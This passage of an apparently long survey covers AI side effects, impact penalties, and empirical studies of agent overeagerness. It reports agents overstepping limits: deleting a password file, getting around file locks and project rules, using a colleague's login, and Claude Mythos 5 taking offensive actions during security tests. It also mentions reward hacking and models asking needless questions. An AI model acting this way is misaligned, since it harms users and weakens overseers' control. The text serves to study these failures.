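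Expecting to learn more also affects when the agent should stop. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) points out that an impact penalty discourages a whole plan if any part of it has a large impact. It proposes that the agent start such a plan but pause for more information before the action that would destroy its options. A robot asked for an omelette could get out the pan and eggs, then check before cracking the first egg.

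### Asking which features may change

A robot with many unknown features must decide which ones to ask about. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes a method in which the robot may change free features, such as its own position, but not locked ones. The robot treats an unknown feature as locked until the person says it is free. Any route that changes only free features is therefore safe, provided that the robot's list of features includes everything the person cares about.

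In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route would dirty a carpet. The alternatives go through an inner door that the robot would have to open, and the faster ones also require moving a box. To find which features matter, the robot first plans as if every unknown feature were free to change, which gives the carpet route. It then plans again with the carpet locked, which brings in the door and a box. It keeps locking combinations of these features until no new ones appear. A third box and an outer door appear in none of the best plans, so the robot has no reason to ask about them.

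Even this shorter list may be too long if the person will answer only a few questions. The robot then picks the set of questions with the smallest maximum regret compared with other sets of the same size. Suppose it already has a safe route and can ask one question. Dirtying the carpet would save 6 steps, and opening the door would save 4. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that it may not dirty the carpet but could have opened the door, so it misses a saving of 4. If it asks about the door, it could miss a saving of 6, so it should ask about the carpet. This calculation requires no probabilities. Minimising regret is safe here because the robot uses it only to choose questions, not to decide what it may change.

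Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 trials on small maps with ten randomly placed carpets. Their algorithm found the best questions in every case they checked against an exhaustive search, and it was faster. Its advantage over a simpler greedy method was largest when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant carpets.

The 2018 method assumes that the robot starts with a safe way to do the task. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) drops this assumption. Staying still would be useless, so a robot with no known safe route asks the person one question at a time until it finds one or can report that none exists.

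The order of the robot's questions affects how many it needs to ask. In one of the paper's examples, two routes share a feature that is free with probability 0.5, and each also has its own feature that is free with probability 0.6. Starting with a feature that is more likely to be free takes 2.24 questions on average. Starting with the shared feature takes 1.7, because if it is locked, that one answer rules out both routes.

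### Too many unknowns

Real tasks change far more things than a route past one vase does. Suppose that tidying a flat is worth 50 and moves 100 objects by one unit each, and that the robot never learned the objects' weights. If the weights are independent and have the same prior as the vase weight, their total has a standard deviation of 5 × √100 = 50. The worst 5% of outcomes are then worth −32 or less, so a robot that plans for them leaves the flat untidy. If it assumes the worst 5% for each object separately, its estimate of the value of tidying falls to about −770.

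The other sources of caution have similar problems. A prior mean of −3 for each weight gives the tidying an expected penalty of 300. A robot that treats every unknown feature as locked can't move anything without permission, and asking about every object could take 100 questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest grouping features that people treat alike so that, for example, one answer covers all the boxes.

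Shrinking the prior's standard deviation from 5 to 0.5 solves the problem for the flat, where the worst 5% of outcomes are now about 42 or lower. But with the same prior, the worst 5% for the vase shortcut are 1.2 or lower, so the robot would usually expect a gain even in bad cases and break the vase. The designer needs a narrow prior for cushions and a wide or pessimistic one for vases, and choosing these priors already requires some knowledge of what people care about.

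### Features missing from the model

An agent can be uncertain about a feature's weight only if its model includes that feature. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021) makes this objection to inverse reward design and feature queries, which assume that the agent's description of the state includes everything it needs to avoid side effects. In the harder lava test, the robot had no feature labelled "lava", but the 50 numbers differed on lava squares, so it could still notice something unfamiliar. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot had recorded each terrain only as a colour, probably none of the linear rewards it considered would have matched the true one well.

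Methods that rely on disagreement have a similar limit. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) describes a method that reduces the reward wherever several value estimates disagree or human ratings vary. In tests with simulated raters, this cut reward hacking by up to 93.6%. However, the method assumes that the error in the reward never exceeds some function of the measured uncertainty.

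Masking can break that assumption. Without a mask, reward networks keep different random weights on an input that never varied in training, so their scores differ when a vase first breaks, and a pessimistic agent treats the difference as a warning. If the designer trains all the networks with a relevance mask that covers the vase, their scores match, and the measured uncertainty is low even though the reward is as wrong as before. A mask that removes false bonuses can therefore also remove the warning.

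Measuring unfamiliarity may not help either, because Yu and colleagues' method depends on the reward model's own features. When they used the features of a random network, accuracy on school mathematics with 512 answers never exceeded 74.9%, against 81.0% for their method. A reward model trained to ignore vases may have no internal feature that changes when one breaks, so the break might not increase the measured unfamiliarity.

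A designer could avoid this by keeping a wide distribution over the weight of a masked feature instead of training the response to zero. Merker and colleagues' method does something similar for underspecified features but not for irrelevant ones, so it protects the vase only if the language model doesn't classify the vase as irrelevant.

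## Relying on what language models already know

Choosing different priors for cushions and vases requires some knowledge of what people care about. A language model may already have it, because it has trained on a lot of text in which people complain about broken heirlooms, deleted files and emails sent to the wrong person. If so, an agent built on a language model starts with a reasonable idea of what to leave alone, and indifference to side effects becomes a much smaller problem.

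### The case for common sense

Most of the methods described so far start with an agent that has no information about vases. RLSP, for example, has to infer from the state of the room that Alice wants her vase intact. When a robot that runs on a language model is told to "go to the purple door", it can draw on the information that vases are fragile, that they usually belong to someone, and that saving two steps isn't worth breaking one. Nobody has to list the hazards in advance, because the model can apply the same knowledge to ones nobody thought of. Masked IRL relies on this ability when it uses a language model to pick out the relevant parts of the state.

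Asking about each of the 100 objects in the flat was impractical, but an agent that uses a language model to tell a vase from a cushion could ask a person about the vase and just move the cushions. The person can also give the agent a limit in ordinary words, such as "don't touch anything on the top shelf", without translating it into a weight.

Some of the evidence supports this view. *Small agents should know what their tools do* tested Qwen3-4B, an open model that is tiny by current standards, as a shopping assistant. The model was told to confirm any irreversible action with the user, but nothing marked which of its 17 tools were irreversible. In 547 tasks, it paid, cancelled or requested a refund without confirmation only 7 times. It could apparently tell from the tools' names and descriptions that placing an order spends money.

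The same model did much worse as an office assistant, taking 94 irreversible actions without confirmation in 498 tasks. It asked before about two thirds of deletions but rarely before sending an email, which the researchers count as irreversible because the recipients will have read it.

### What a reward for success leaves out

After pretraining, developers train models by reinforcement learning, often on tasks that a program can check. For a coding task, the program runs a set of tests and gives a reward of 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail. An agent that fixes the bug gets 1 whether or not it also deletes an unrelated file. The file has a weight of zero in this reward, like the vase in Alice's room.

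But the agent starts with the original model's behaviour, and how its caution changes depends on whether caution makes success less likely. Suppose an agent can do a task carefully or carelessly, and before this training it is careless 5% of the time. Training maximises the average reward minus κ times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the agent's behaviour has moved from the original model's. Under the best policy, each option's probability is its original probability times exp(reward/κ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The table uses invented success rates and κ = 0.05.

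| Situation | Average reward, careful | Average reward, careless | Careless after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ways succeed equally often | 0.90 | 0.90 | 5% |
| The careless way succeeds slightly more often | 0.90 | 0.95 | 12.5% |
| The careless way succeeds much more often | 0.70 | 0.90 | 74% |
| The same, with 0.5 subtracted for carelessness | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.01% |

In the first row, the reward contains no information about carelessness and the agent stays as careful as it was. A zero weight in the reward therefore doesn't erase what a model has learned from text. But if the careful way succeeds even slightly less often, the agent becomes careless almost every time as κ approaches zero.

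Asking questions can easily create such a gap. If nobody in the training environment answers, an agent that stops to ask gets no reward. *Task Success Is Not Enough* measured something close to this on its set of office tasks, SABench. The researchers instructed three models to stop and ask before contacting outsiders or changing anything the user had not named. Unauthorised changes fell by 52–71%, but the share of tasks completed fell by 13–17 percentage points. A developer who used task completion as the reward would be training the models not to ask.

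A check on the final state has the same gap if it looks only at what the user requested. In one SABench task, a user asks the agent to respond to a client's complaint about a software fault, and another tool contains an open support ticket about the same fault. Four of the eleven models replied to the client and also commented on the ticket. A program that checks only for the reply would pass all four. SABench catches the comment because it lists the changes each task permits and counts any other change as a violation, apart from bookkeeping such as marking an answered email as read. Listing permissions is practical here because the agent has just 18 ways to change anything, far fewer than a robot in a flat has.

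It is less certain whether outcome-only rewards explain careless behaviour in deployed models. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) says that Moonshot AI reported its model Kimi K3 was excessively proactive and guessed that training on long tasks was the cause. A direct test would train copies of one model with and without a reward for leaving other things alone, but none of the studies of deployed agents discussed below did this.

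### Unauthorised changes in office work

SABench is the clearest measure of how often models overstep on ordinary requests. The researchers ran each of its 201 tasks once on each of 11 models, and the models made an unauthorised change in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs. The table shows the results for six of the models.

| Model | Met the goal | Made an unauthorised change | Acted on an ambiguous request without asking |
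|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.6% | 5.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.1% | 7.5% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.5% | 12.4% | 40.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 13.4% | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6% | 23.9% | 62.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 90.5% | 25.9% | 60.0% |

Ability at the task doesn't explain why some models make unauthorised changes more often than others. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 met the goal about equally often, but DeepSeek made such changes three times as often.

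Of the successful runs, 12.8% included an unauthorised change, but 192 of those 252 runs were on ambiguous requests, such as forwarding Alice's "Q3 Plan" email when Alice has sent two with that subject. SABench has 45 such requests. The right response is to ask, so these tasks have no goal to check, and every run of them counts as successful. On clear requests, 60 of 1,477 successful runs (4.1%) included an unauthorised change. At that rate, someone who gives an agent 50 clear instructions a day would still get about two unrequested changes a day.

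The models asked a clarifying question in 56.8% of the ambiguous runs and made a change first in 38.8%, although their instructions told them to ask instead of guessing. They acted without asking 10.6% of the time when the item stood alone, but 76.1% of the time when it belonged to something larger, such as an email thread or a recurring meeting. The researchers can't tell whether the models missed the ambiguity or noticed it and ignored the instruction.

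Models can ask too often. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the fewest unauthorised changes but also asked the most needless questions. It ended 17.3% of the clear tasks with a question and nothing done, compared with 2.6% for Gemini 3 Flash.

People don't entirely agree on what counts as unauthorised either. Three volunteers judged 106 possible changes without seeing SABench's verdicts. They reached a clear majority on 78 and agreed with SABench on 72 of those. The other six were changes that SABench prohibits but the volunteers would have allowed, so the benchmark is probably a little strict. Counting only changes visible to outsiders lowers the overall rate from 15.2% to 7.6%. A good human assistant might also make some of the remaining changes, like adding that comment to the ticket.

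### Coding agents

Coding agents can do more damage because they can run commands and delete files on the user's computer. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, tested four products that give a language model this kind of access: Claude Code, OpenHands, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a messy folder. The folder contains obvious rubbish and an old-looking file with the only copy of a live system's passwords. A cautious agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the other file. Three of the four products deleted the password file.

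The researchers also wrote 76 scenarios in two versions, identical except that one stated what the agent was allowed to do. They ran both versions in Claude Code with three models and recorded how often the agent did something outside the user's request.

| Model | With the statement | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

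This result only partly supports the common-sense view. The models mostly respected written limits, and writing down a limit is much easier than specifying a weight. But on that view the models should infer limits that nobody has written down, and they did that less reliably.

The size of the effect is uncertain. In their main set of 500 scenarios, Qu and colleagues varied four other features, including the style of the prompt and the number of distracting files. The effect for GLM-4.6 was 2.6 percentage points in that set, compared with 17.1 before. They regard the larger figure as an upper bound, measured on scenarios in which the statement matters most.

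In the main set, the software around a model could also matter more than the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands, which checks more often before continuing. The extra checking didn't obviously reduce success. Across the three models tested in every product, OpenHands completed 74.8% of tasks and Claude Code 69.9%, although the OpenHands figures leave out runs that timed out.

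*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, complicates that comparison. They ran 10,000 harmless requests through the same four products with five models. The agents overstepped in 19.51% of runs, ranging from 4.8% for GPT-5.3-Codex in Gemini CLI to 57.2% for GLM-5 in OpenHands. GLM-5 overstepped in only 8.0% of runs in Claude Code. The choice of product accounted for 56% of the variation that the researchers' statistical model explained, the choice of language model for 21%, and particular combinations of the two for the rest.

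OpenHands had the lowest rates in the first study and the highest in the second. With Sonnet 4.6, its rate went from 1.1% to 42.8%. Part of the reason may be that *SNARE* counts any unrequested file that the agent adds or removes, so a harmless leftover file counts as overstepping. It also favours scenarios that have already caused trouble and adds wording that nudges the agent to go too far. *SNARE* therefore describes 19.51% as the rate at which overstepping could be provoked, which is probably higher than the rate in everyday use. It isn't clear which product is safest, but both studies found that the same model can overstep rarely in one product and often in another, so an agent's behaviour depends on more than what the model knows.

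Lim and Neo tried to get closer to everyday use. They took 100 real coding sessions from a public collection, cut each one partway through, and continued it with the model under test as the coding agent and a second language model as the user. A judge compared some of these continuations with the original sessions and found them about equally realistic. With three models and three situations, this made 900 tests.

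Roughly seven in ten of these tests got the lowest possible score for overeagerness, 1 out of 10. The rates for specific behaviours varied enormously between situations:

- When the agent's own login failed and a colleague's was lying around in a nearby file, the models used the colleague's in 1–6% of tests.
- When the user only asked questions, such as why some code was slow, GPT-5.6 Terra edited files anyway in 6% of tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15% and Kimi K3 in 31%.
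- When a file that the agent needed to edit was locked, the models tried to get round the lock in 87–94% of tests.

The last figure may be less alarming than it looks, because a locked file may simply have the wrong settings, which a helpful colleague might well fix. Lim and Neo therefore repeated the test with a project rule that prohibited editing or unlocking locked files. With this rule, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never got round the lock, but Kimi K3 still did in 13% of tests.

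The low figure for the colleague's login is less reassuring than it looks, because in some tests the agent never came across the login. The figures for questions include edits to comments and documentation, which a human reviewer didn't consider overstepping.

### Training on careful examples

If outcome-only rewards can reduce a model's caution, an obvious remedy is to train on examples of careful behaviour. *Small agents should know what their tools do* tried this with Qwen3-4B. About 6,000 of the training examples were built from some 3,000 simulated office tasks, in which the assistant always confirmed irreversible actions before taking them. About 15,000 more were examples of tool use from public collections.

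On office tasks, the first trained version took no unconfirmed actions, down from 94 before training. The researchers then tested the trained models on the shopping tasks, which used tools that had never appeared in training. The untrained model had made 7 unconfirmed payments, cancellations and refunds, while five versions trained on different mixtures of examples made between 19 and 64. When the user asked to buy something, these versions paid without asking in 13 to 19 of 28 tasks, and sometimes paid again when the user objected to the wording of the reply.

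The trained models were otherwise better at the shopping tasks. The version with the standard mixture completed 83% of them, up from 74%, so a general loss of ability can't explain the result. The paper's explanation is that the models learned to confirm before using tools with particular names, rather than before doing anything irreversible. To test this, the researchers labelled each tool with its effects on the world, and renamed the office tools in a third of the simulated examples. Unconfirmed actions fell only from 24 to 19, which could be due to chance.

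Another mixture taught the model to decline when none of its tools suited the request, but its unconfirmed actions rose to 64, the worst result of all. Learning a sharper distinction between calling a tool and declining seems to have made the model less likely to ask before acting. A version trained on pairs of good and bad actions made only 5 unconfirmed calls, but its success rate was 16.6 points lower than a comparable model trained without the bad examples.

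Nothing in this training rewarded carelessness. In the table of careful and careless options, equal rewards left caution unchanged, but that calculation treats each situation separately. In a neural network, training on one situation also changes behaviour in others, so a model can become less cautious in a shop while learning to be cautious in an office. The study covers only small models, with up to 4 billion parameters, and larger ones may generalise better. The researchers saw the same pattern in three other small models, but the comparison is weak for two of them because their untrained versions completed few tasks of any kind. Those versions rarely got as far as paying, so they had few chances to pay without asking.

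### Knowing and acting

The whole case for common sense assumes that a model will act on what it knows. Two publications by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, suggest that models don't always do this.

In an assessment of incidents during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic describes a run in which Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers edited the record to make the truth more obvious, the model acknowledged that real harm was more likely but still took offensive actions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes acts recklessly or destructively in pursuit of a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicates it is aware that the actions are transgressive while taking them.

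The coding sessions contain milder examples. In one, GPT-5.6 Terra correctly identified a lock as a deliberate protection, removed it, and finished the session without telling the user. In another, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote that switching to a colleague's account might be risky, then decided in the next sentence to try it. Kimi K3 noted that a project rule prohibited changing a file and concluded that it needed a way around the rule.

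One way to tell ignorance from indifference is to give the agent the missing information and see whether it behaves differently. The written rule stopped GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro from unlocking files, so they had probably lacked a clear instruction. The rule did not always stop Kimi K3, and Mythos 5 continued despite clearer signs that it was not in a simulation. In these last two cases, the relevant feature was present in what the model read and wrote but had too little influence on what it did. A better description of the situation won't fix that, so training has to increase the feature's influence.

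However, these studies compared behaviour with a boundary that the researchers had drawn, and none of them measured a learned weight. An agent may cross that boundary because it gives little weight to the harm, because it gives a lot of weight to finishing the task, or because it wrongly concludes that the user would approve. Written reasoning helps to separate these explanations, but it isn't fully reliable evidence, since Mythos 5's reasoning about being in a simulation didn't match its actions. Test conditions can also be unusual. In July 2026, Mythos 5 pursued an unauthorised attack during a security test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* explains that such tests are deliberately permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off, so they show what a model may do when little restrains it.

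### Newer models

Some of the stronger models released since most of these tests are more careful. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI applies in its products, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. OpenAI also found GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely to take destructive or unauthorised actions in realistic browsing and office settings, such as losing data or making unapproved transactions.

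An outside test of the same model was less favourable, with AISI reporting in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra took one kind of unsanctioned action in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The two findings are compatible because the tests differ. OpenAI designed its scope test in response to a known incident, and a model can improve on the kind of failure its developer is looking for while getting worse on another. The small shopping assistants showed a similar pattern when their training covered only the office.

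In its system card for the newer models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment will cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", because the incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

Good results on new models may also fail to carry over to real use, because capable models increasingly recognise artificial tests and change their behaviour. Lim and Neo designed their method to reduce this problem. A model raised the possibility that the situation was artificial in only 5 of their 900 tests, compared with 1 in 100 of the real sessions. As of November 2026, they had applied the method to three models, none from Anthropic or Google.

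## Can an agent be cautious without knowing what people value?

AUP reduced side effects in SafeLife without any information about what people value, whereas a language model that leaves an heirloom alone is using what it has learned about people. Researchers disagree about how far caution without such information can go. Supporters of general penalties expect them to work widely because damage gets in the way of most goals. Critics reply that every action changes something, so penalizing change means little until someone specifies which changes matter.

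### The case for a separate penalty

In the AXRP interview, Krakovna described research on side effects as "minimalistic value alignment". Specifying everything people want is hard, but a rule such as keeping impact low may be easier to state and could prevent catastrophes even if the agent fell short in other ways. Nobody would need a full theory of human values to see that an AI system that turned the Earth into paperclips had violated such a rule.

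Krakovna and colleagues also argued that listing every possible disruption, or correcting the reward by trial and error, takes a lot of human work and is unlikely to scale to varied environments. They doubted that supervision alone would teach an agent to be cautious in general, because that depends on how varied the supervised situations are and how well the agent generalises from them. The small language models that learned to ask before acting in an office, but then paid without asking in a shop, are a later example of this problem.

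A separate penalty may also make the reward easier to understand. The penalty describes what to avoid, so a designer can inspect or adjust it without changing the part that describes the task. Krakovna was not very certain how much this helps. She also worried that a penalty that seemed to work could give designers a false sense of security and lead them to leave out better safeguards.

### The bucket of water

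Stuart Armstrong set out the best-known counterexample in *Reversible changes* (2019). A robot's fastest route runs through a shallow pool, and on the way it would kick a bucket of water into the pool. The water in the bucket has a slightly different balance of salts from the water in the pool. How hard the same kick is to undo depends on why people value the water. If they only want a bucketful of water, the robot can refill the bucket from the pool. If someone has balanced the salts for an industrial process, undoing the kick takes a lot of work. If the water is from the last bath that someone's late husband took, nothing can undo it.

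Always avoiding the bucket doesn't solve the problem. Almost every action permanently rules out some possible states, so a robot that avoided every action that would be terrible under some conceivable goal would never act. Armstrong concludes that only human preferences can determine when kicking the bucket is forbidden, allowed or required.

In the comments, Michael Cohen replied that AUP might capture part of the difference anyway. Few goals depend on particular molecules, so for most goals, losing the water only means having to replace it. Suppose the robot has 100 auxiliary goals. If 30 of them need the industrial mixture and each loses 5 when the robot spills it, the average change is 1.5. If just one goal depends on the bath water and loses 10, the average change is 0.1. The penalty roughly reflects how widely useful the water is, and barely reflects the widow's loss.

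Turner objected to the whole framing. AUP is meant to stop the agent from taking away people's power, so that they can still get it to do what they want, rather than to work out what they would mind losing. This makes caution without knowledge of people's values more plausible for some harms than for others. An agent that seizes control of its surroundings becomes better at pursuing nearly any goal, so the change should be detectable even with random goals, unless the agent finds a loophole such as building a helper. A change to the bath water is harder to detect this way because the water matters to one person and affects almost no other goal.

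Krakovna replied that a penalty can include some information about values. If the robot has to put out a fire on the far side of the pool, the designer can set a low penalty so that it kicks the bucket. If the bucket's contents are precious, the designer can give more weight to the states or goals that depend on them. She thought an impact measure was still worthwhile if it needed less information about preferences than learning people's values in general. Armstrong said he was in "full agreement", because people with very different values can agree on what counts as low impact. By 2021 Krakovna thought that a useful measure with no information about values was probably impossible, and credited the point to Rohin Shah. The two sides had therefore moved closer, but they still disagreed about how much information people must provide.

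A theorem in Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), shows that if an agent can never learn the true reward, and the set of possible rewards is large enough, no policy can guarantee more than half of the achievable value. For example, an agent at a fork may know only that people want it to go either left or right. If it always goes left, it may lose everything, while tossing a coin gets half the value on average. Learning the answer later often doesn't help if the agent has to make an irreversible choice first. But the theorem describes the worst case over many possible rewards, and a penalty for side effects might still work well for the rewards people actually have.

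### "Syntactic" and "semantic" caution

Armstrong states the complaint more generally in *AI, learn to be conservative, then learn to be less so*. He calls existing penalties "syntactic" because they rely on a formula for staying close to a baseline. He wants a more "semantic" approach that would learn which side effects people want to avoid and how much each one matters.

His examples are Krakovna's sushi and vase boards. The robot should leave the sushi on the belt, because it is good for people to eat what they ordered, but it should take the vase off and keep it off, because a needlessly smashed vase is bad. Krakovna and colleagues looked for a formula that gave the right behaviour on both boards, and they used their own knowledge of sushi and vases to decide which behaviour was right. So some human values entered through the choice of formula, even though they don't appear in it.

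*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* distinguishes the baseline in side-effects research, which is a reference point for measuring change, from a standard for judging how good the result is. A robot can stay close to the baseline and still do badly if people needed something to change.

### Trains, apples and batteries

Shah and colleagues compared the two approaches most directly. They tested RLSP, which infers preferences from the state of the room, against a robot that followed only the specified reward and two robots with impact penalties. One penalty applied to any change from the starting state's features, and the other was undiscounted relative reachability with an inaction baseline.

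| Test | Specified reward only | Penalty on feature changes | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on Alice's route | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Toy train | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Apple harvest | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Batteries, easy | Passes | Passes if the penalty is small | Passes if the penalty is small | Passes |
| Batteries, hard | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
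| Far-away vase | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |

In the toy-train test, a train moves along a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The robot with the feature penalty immediately broke the train to stop it from moving. An intact train that has moved differs from the starting state in two features, the location it left and the location it entered. A train broken at its starting point differs only in the feature that records whether it is broken. The other penalty avoided this mistake because the train also moves in the inaction baseline, and breaking it makes many states unreachable. The feature penalty therefore failed because of its baseline rather than because it lacked information about values.

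RLSP gave broken trains a negative weight and the train's location no weight, because a preference about location would not have helped explain the state of the room. Krakovna and colleagues had expected RLSP to interfere with moving objects because it starts from the initial state, but it did not do so here.

The apple test has three trees and a basket that already contains two apples. The specified reward is zero, so the robot must infer that Alice wants apples picked. RLSP inferred this from the basket and harvested more. Neither penalty made the robot harvest apples, because a penalty can only subtract reward and so can never make picking an apple better than doing nothing. Not harvesting is hardly a failure of caution. Shah and colleagues were not sure that RLSP's success was desirable, since a robot that infers tasks might do those instead of the one it was given.

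In the more revealing battery test, the train is unbreakable but stops after ten steps without a new battery, and the supply of batteries is never replenished. Alice started with two batteries and has one left. She wants the train to keep running and the robot to be at the purple door. The specified reward covers both goals in the easy version but only the door in the hard version.

Both penalties treat using the last battery as a side effect. Suppose that using the battery adds 0.5 to the relative reachability penalty. In the easy version, if a running train adds 5 to the reward, the robot uses the battery when the penalty's scale β is below 10. In the hard version, the running train adds nothing to the reward, so no value of β can make the robot use the battery. Relative reachability also doesn't penalize letting the train stop, because the train stops in the inaction baseline too. The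 feature penalty does count a stopped train as a change, because the train was running at the start. But it also counts the missing battery, and the robot with this penalty failed the hard version too.

RLSP passed both versions, partly because it wrongly inferred that Alice disliked batteries. It also inferred that she liked the train running, but the running train and missing battery gave it almost no evidence to separate the two preferences. Both led to the same action in this test, but a robot that had learned to avoid batteries might throw away spare ones elsewhere.

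In three of the six tests, the two vase rooms and the toy train, the robot only has to leave something alone. Relative reachability passed all three. RLSP passed two, because the vase in one room was too far from Alice's route for its survival to reveal anything about her preferences. RLSP did better where people wanted something changed. In these tests, information about values was most useful for permitting good changes, while relative reachability's general penalty protected things even when people had left no evidence that they valued them.

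The comparison is limited because Shah and colleagues designed the rooms to show RLSP's properties and gave RLSP hand-written features that relative reachability does not need. They also tuned the balance between the specified reward and the added term for every method.

### The chemical plant

Penalising all changes equally can also push an agent towards the more harmful option. Lindner and colleagues illustrate this with an AI system that runs a chemical plant and gets a reward proportional to production. The designer penalises the mass of waste released, compared with a plant that is switched off. The system can choose among reactions whose waste ranges from harmless oxygen to poison.

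Suppose reaction A makes 10 units of product and 2 units of toxic waste, while reaction B makes 9 units of product and 5 units of oxygen. Each unit of waste subtracts λ.

| λ | Reaction A | Reaction B | Plant off | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 | 0 | A |
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 0 | A |
| 4 | 2 | −11 | 0 | A |
| 6 | −2 | −21 | 0 | Off |

People would prefer B, but the system doesn't choose it at any value of λ. It produces poison when λ is below 5 and nothing when λ is above 5.

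Weighting each waste product by its harm solves the problem. If each unit of oxygen counts as 0 and each unit of toxic waste as 3, then at λ = 1 reaction A is worth 4 and reaction B is still worth 9. The weights can be rough, since any toxic weight above 0.5 gives the same choice. But someone has to know which products are toxic. Lindner and colleagues warn that a designer can misjudge these weights just as easily as the original reward.

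A defender of general penalties could object that mass is a crude measure. Poison that kills a river's fish removes options that oxygen doesn't, so relative reachability might rank the reactions correctly if the agent's model includes the fish. AUP could still fail to penalize the damage, because killing the fish may not affect how well a system that runs a plant can pursue its auxiliary goals.

A penalty on all changes also discourages good ones. Lindner and colleagues point out that the penalty would discourage capturing carbon dioxide even if the plant could do it at no cost. In Shah and Krasheninnikov's example, a robot asked for coffee might buy a cup instead of making one, to avoid affecting the water and the coffee maker.

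### How much people have to say

Armstrong proposes making the agent very conservative and then relaxing it. He suggests building many simulated environments like the sushi and vase boards, some containing the AI agent and some containing simulated people. The agent would learn what is acceptable from what typically happens. For instance, people often eat the sushi they order and rarely put precious vases on unsafe conveyor belts.

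The method would not require anyone to label side effects, but it would require many examples of ordinary life and a world that goes tolerably well without the agent. It treats what is common as acceptable. Armstrong expects the first version to be far too conservative. For example, an AI surgeon might hurt its patients to keep their pain after an operation at the usual level. Armstrong does not explain in the post how the second stage would relax this caution. To correct the surgeon, someone would have to tell it that less pain is better, which is a judgement about values.

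The impact penalty could instead fade as the agent learns what people want, as *Four ways an impact measure could help alignment* suggests. It would have to fade separately for each feature. In the earlier example, 10,000 comparisons about saved steps taught the robot nothing about vases, so a penalty that faded with the total amount of evidence would stop protecting the vase once the robot was confident about the steps. People would also have to provide choices in which the vase was at stake. The method in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* instead relaxes after harmless steps, so it depends on someone recognising harm.

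Krakovna prefers to put values into the penalty itself. People's feedback could determine how much weight each state gets, or the agent could infer the weights from how people have left their surroundings. Another option is to choose a description of the world that is as coarse as possible while still capturing the differences people care about. It might record whether a vase is red or green, but not where its molecules are. Krakovna hoped an agent trained on household tasks would learn such features by itself, but had not tested this.

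Daniel Filan doubts that this saves much work. In an answer to the forum question *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, he notes that even a small action can change whom people meet and which children they have. To penalize important effects but not these, the designer needs a description of the world very close to the one people use when they judge outcomes. Obtaining it may take as much human input as learning people's values, in which case the designer could drop the penalty. Filan called this an impression, not a firm belief. He could be wrong, since a very rough idea of which waste was harmful was enough in the chemical plant example.

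Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) measure harm instead of change, and define harm using causal models. They used their definition to choose drug doses, where doctors already have a fairly clear idea of what makes an outcome worse. The definition is less helpful in a house full of unfamiliar objects, where the agent would first have to find out which outcomes are bad.

Lindner and colleagues suggest the least demanding option, which is for the agent to ask people when the penalty is high. People then have to answer only when the agent is about to change a lot. This would work for the battery, because Alice could tell the robot to use it, but not for the bath water, because a change of 0.1 is too small to prompt a question.

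### An experiment that would separate the views

In many existing environments, the harmful change is also the one that removes the most options, so we can't tell from an agent's success whether it needs to know what people value. Researchers could test this by building environments where the harmful change removes few options and the harmless one removes many.

Suppose a robot can reach a door by two equally short routes. On one it would knock a wedding ring down a drain, and on the other it would crush five cardboard boxes waiting for recycling. If each object is either intact or lost, losing the ring makes half the states unreachable, a penalty of 0.5 under relative reachability. Crushing the boxes makes 31 of every 32 states unreachable, a penalty of 0.97. The robot therefore takes the route that loses the ring at any positive penalty weight β. A test should also include a second room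 with one worthless object and five heirlooms, so that an agent can't pass in both rooms by always choosing the larger change.

The researchers would then let each agent ask people a fixed number of questions. If the robot learns that nobody cares about the boxes, it can treat all states that differ only in the boxes as the same. Crushing them then has a penalty of 0 while losing the ring still has a penalty of 0.5, so the robot spares the ring after a single answer. In larger environments, the researchers could compare how many answers a weighted penalty and a method that learns the whole reward each need to prevent most of the harm. The penalty should need far fewer if Krakovna is right, and about as many if Filan is right.

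*HarvestBench* (2026) offers a useful way to score such a test. It measures whether language-model agents will spend fuel to avoid killing animals when their task never mentions the harm, and it distinguishes the fuel an agent spends from what the agent says about animals. In the room with the ring, researchers could lengthen the safe route one step at a time and record when the robot stops taking it.

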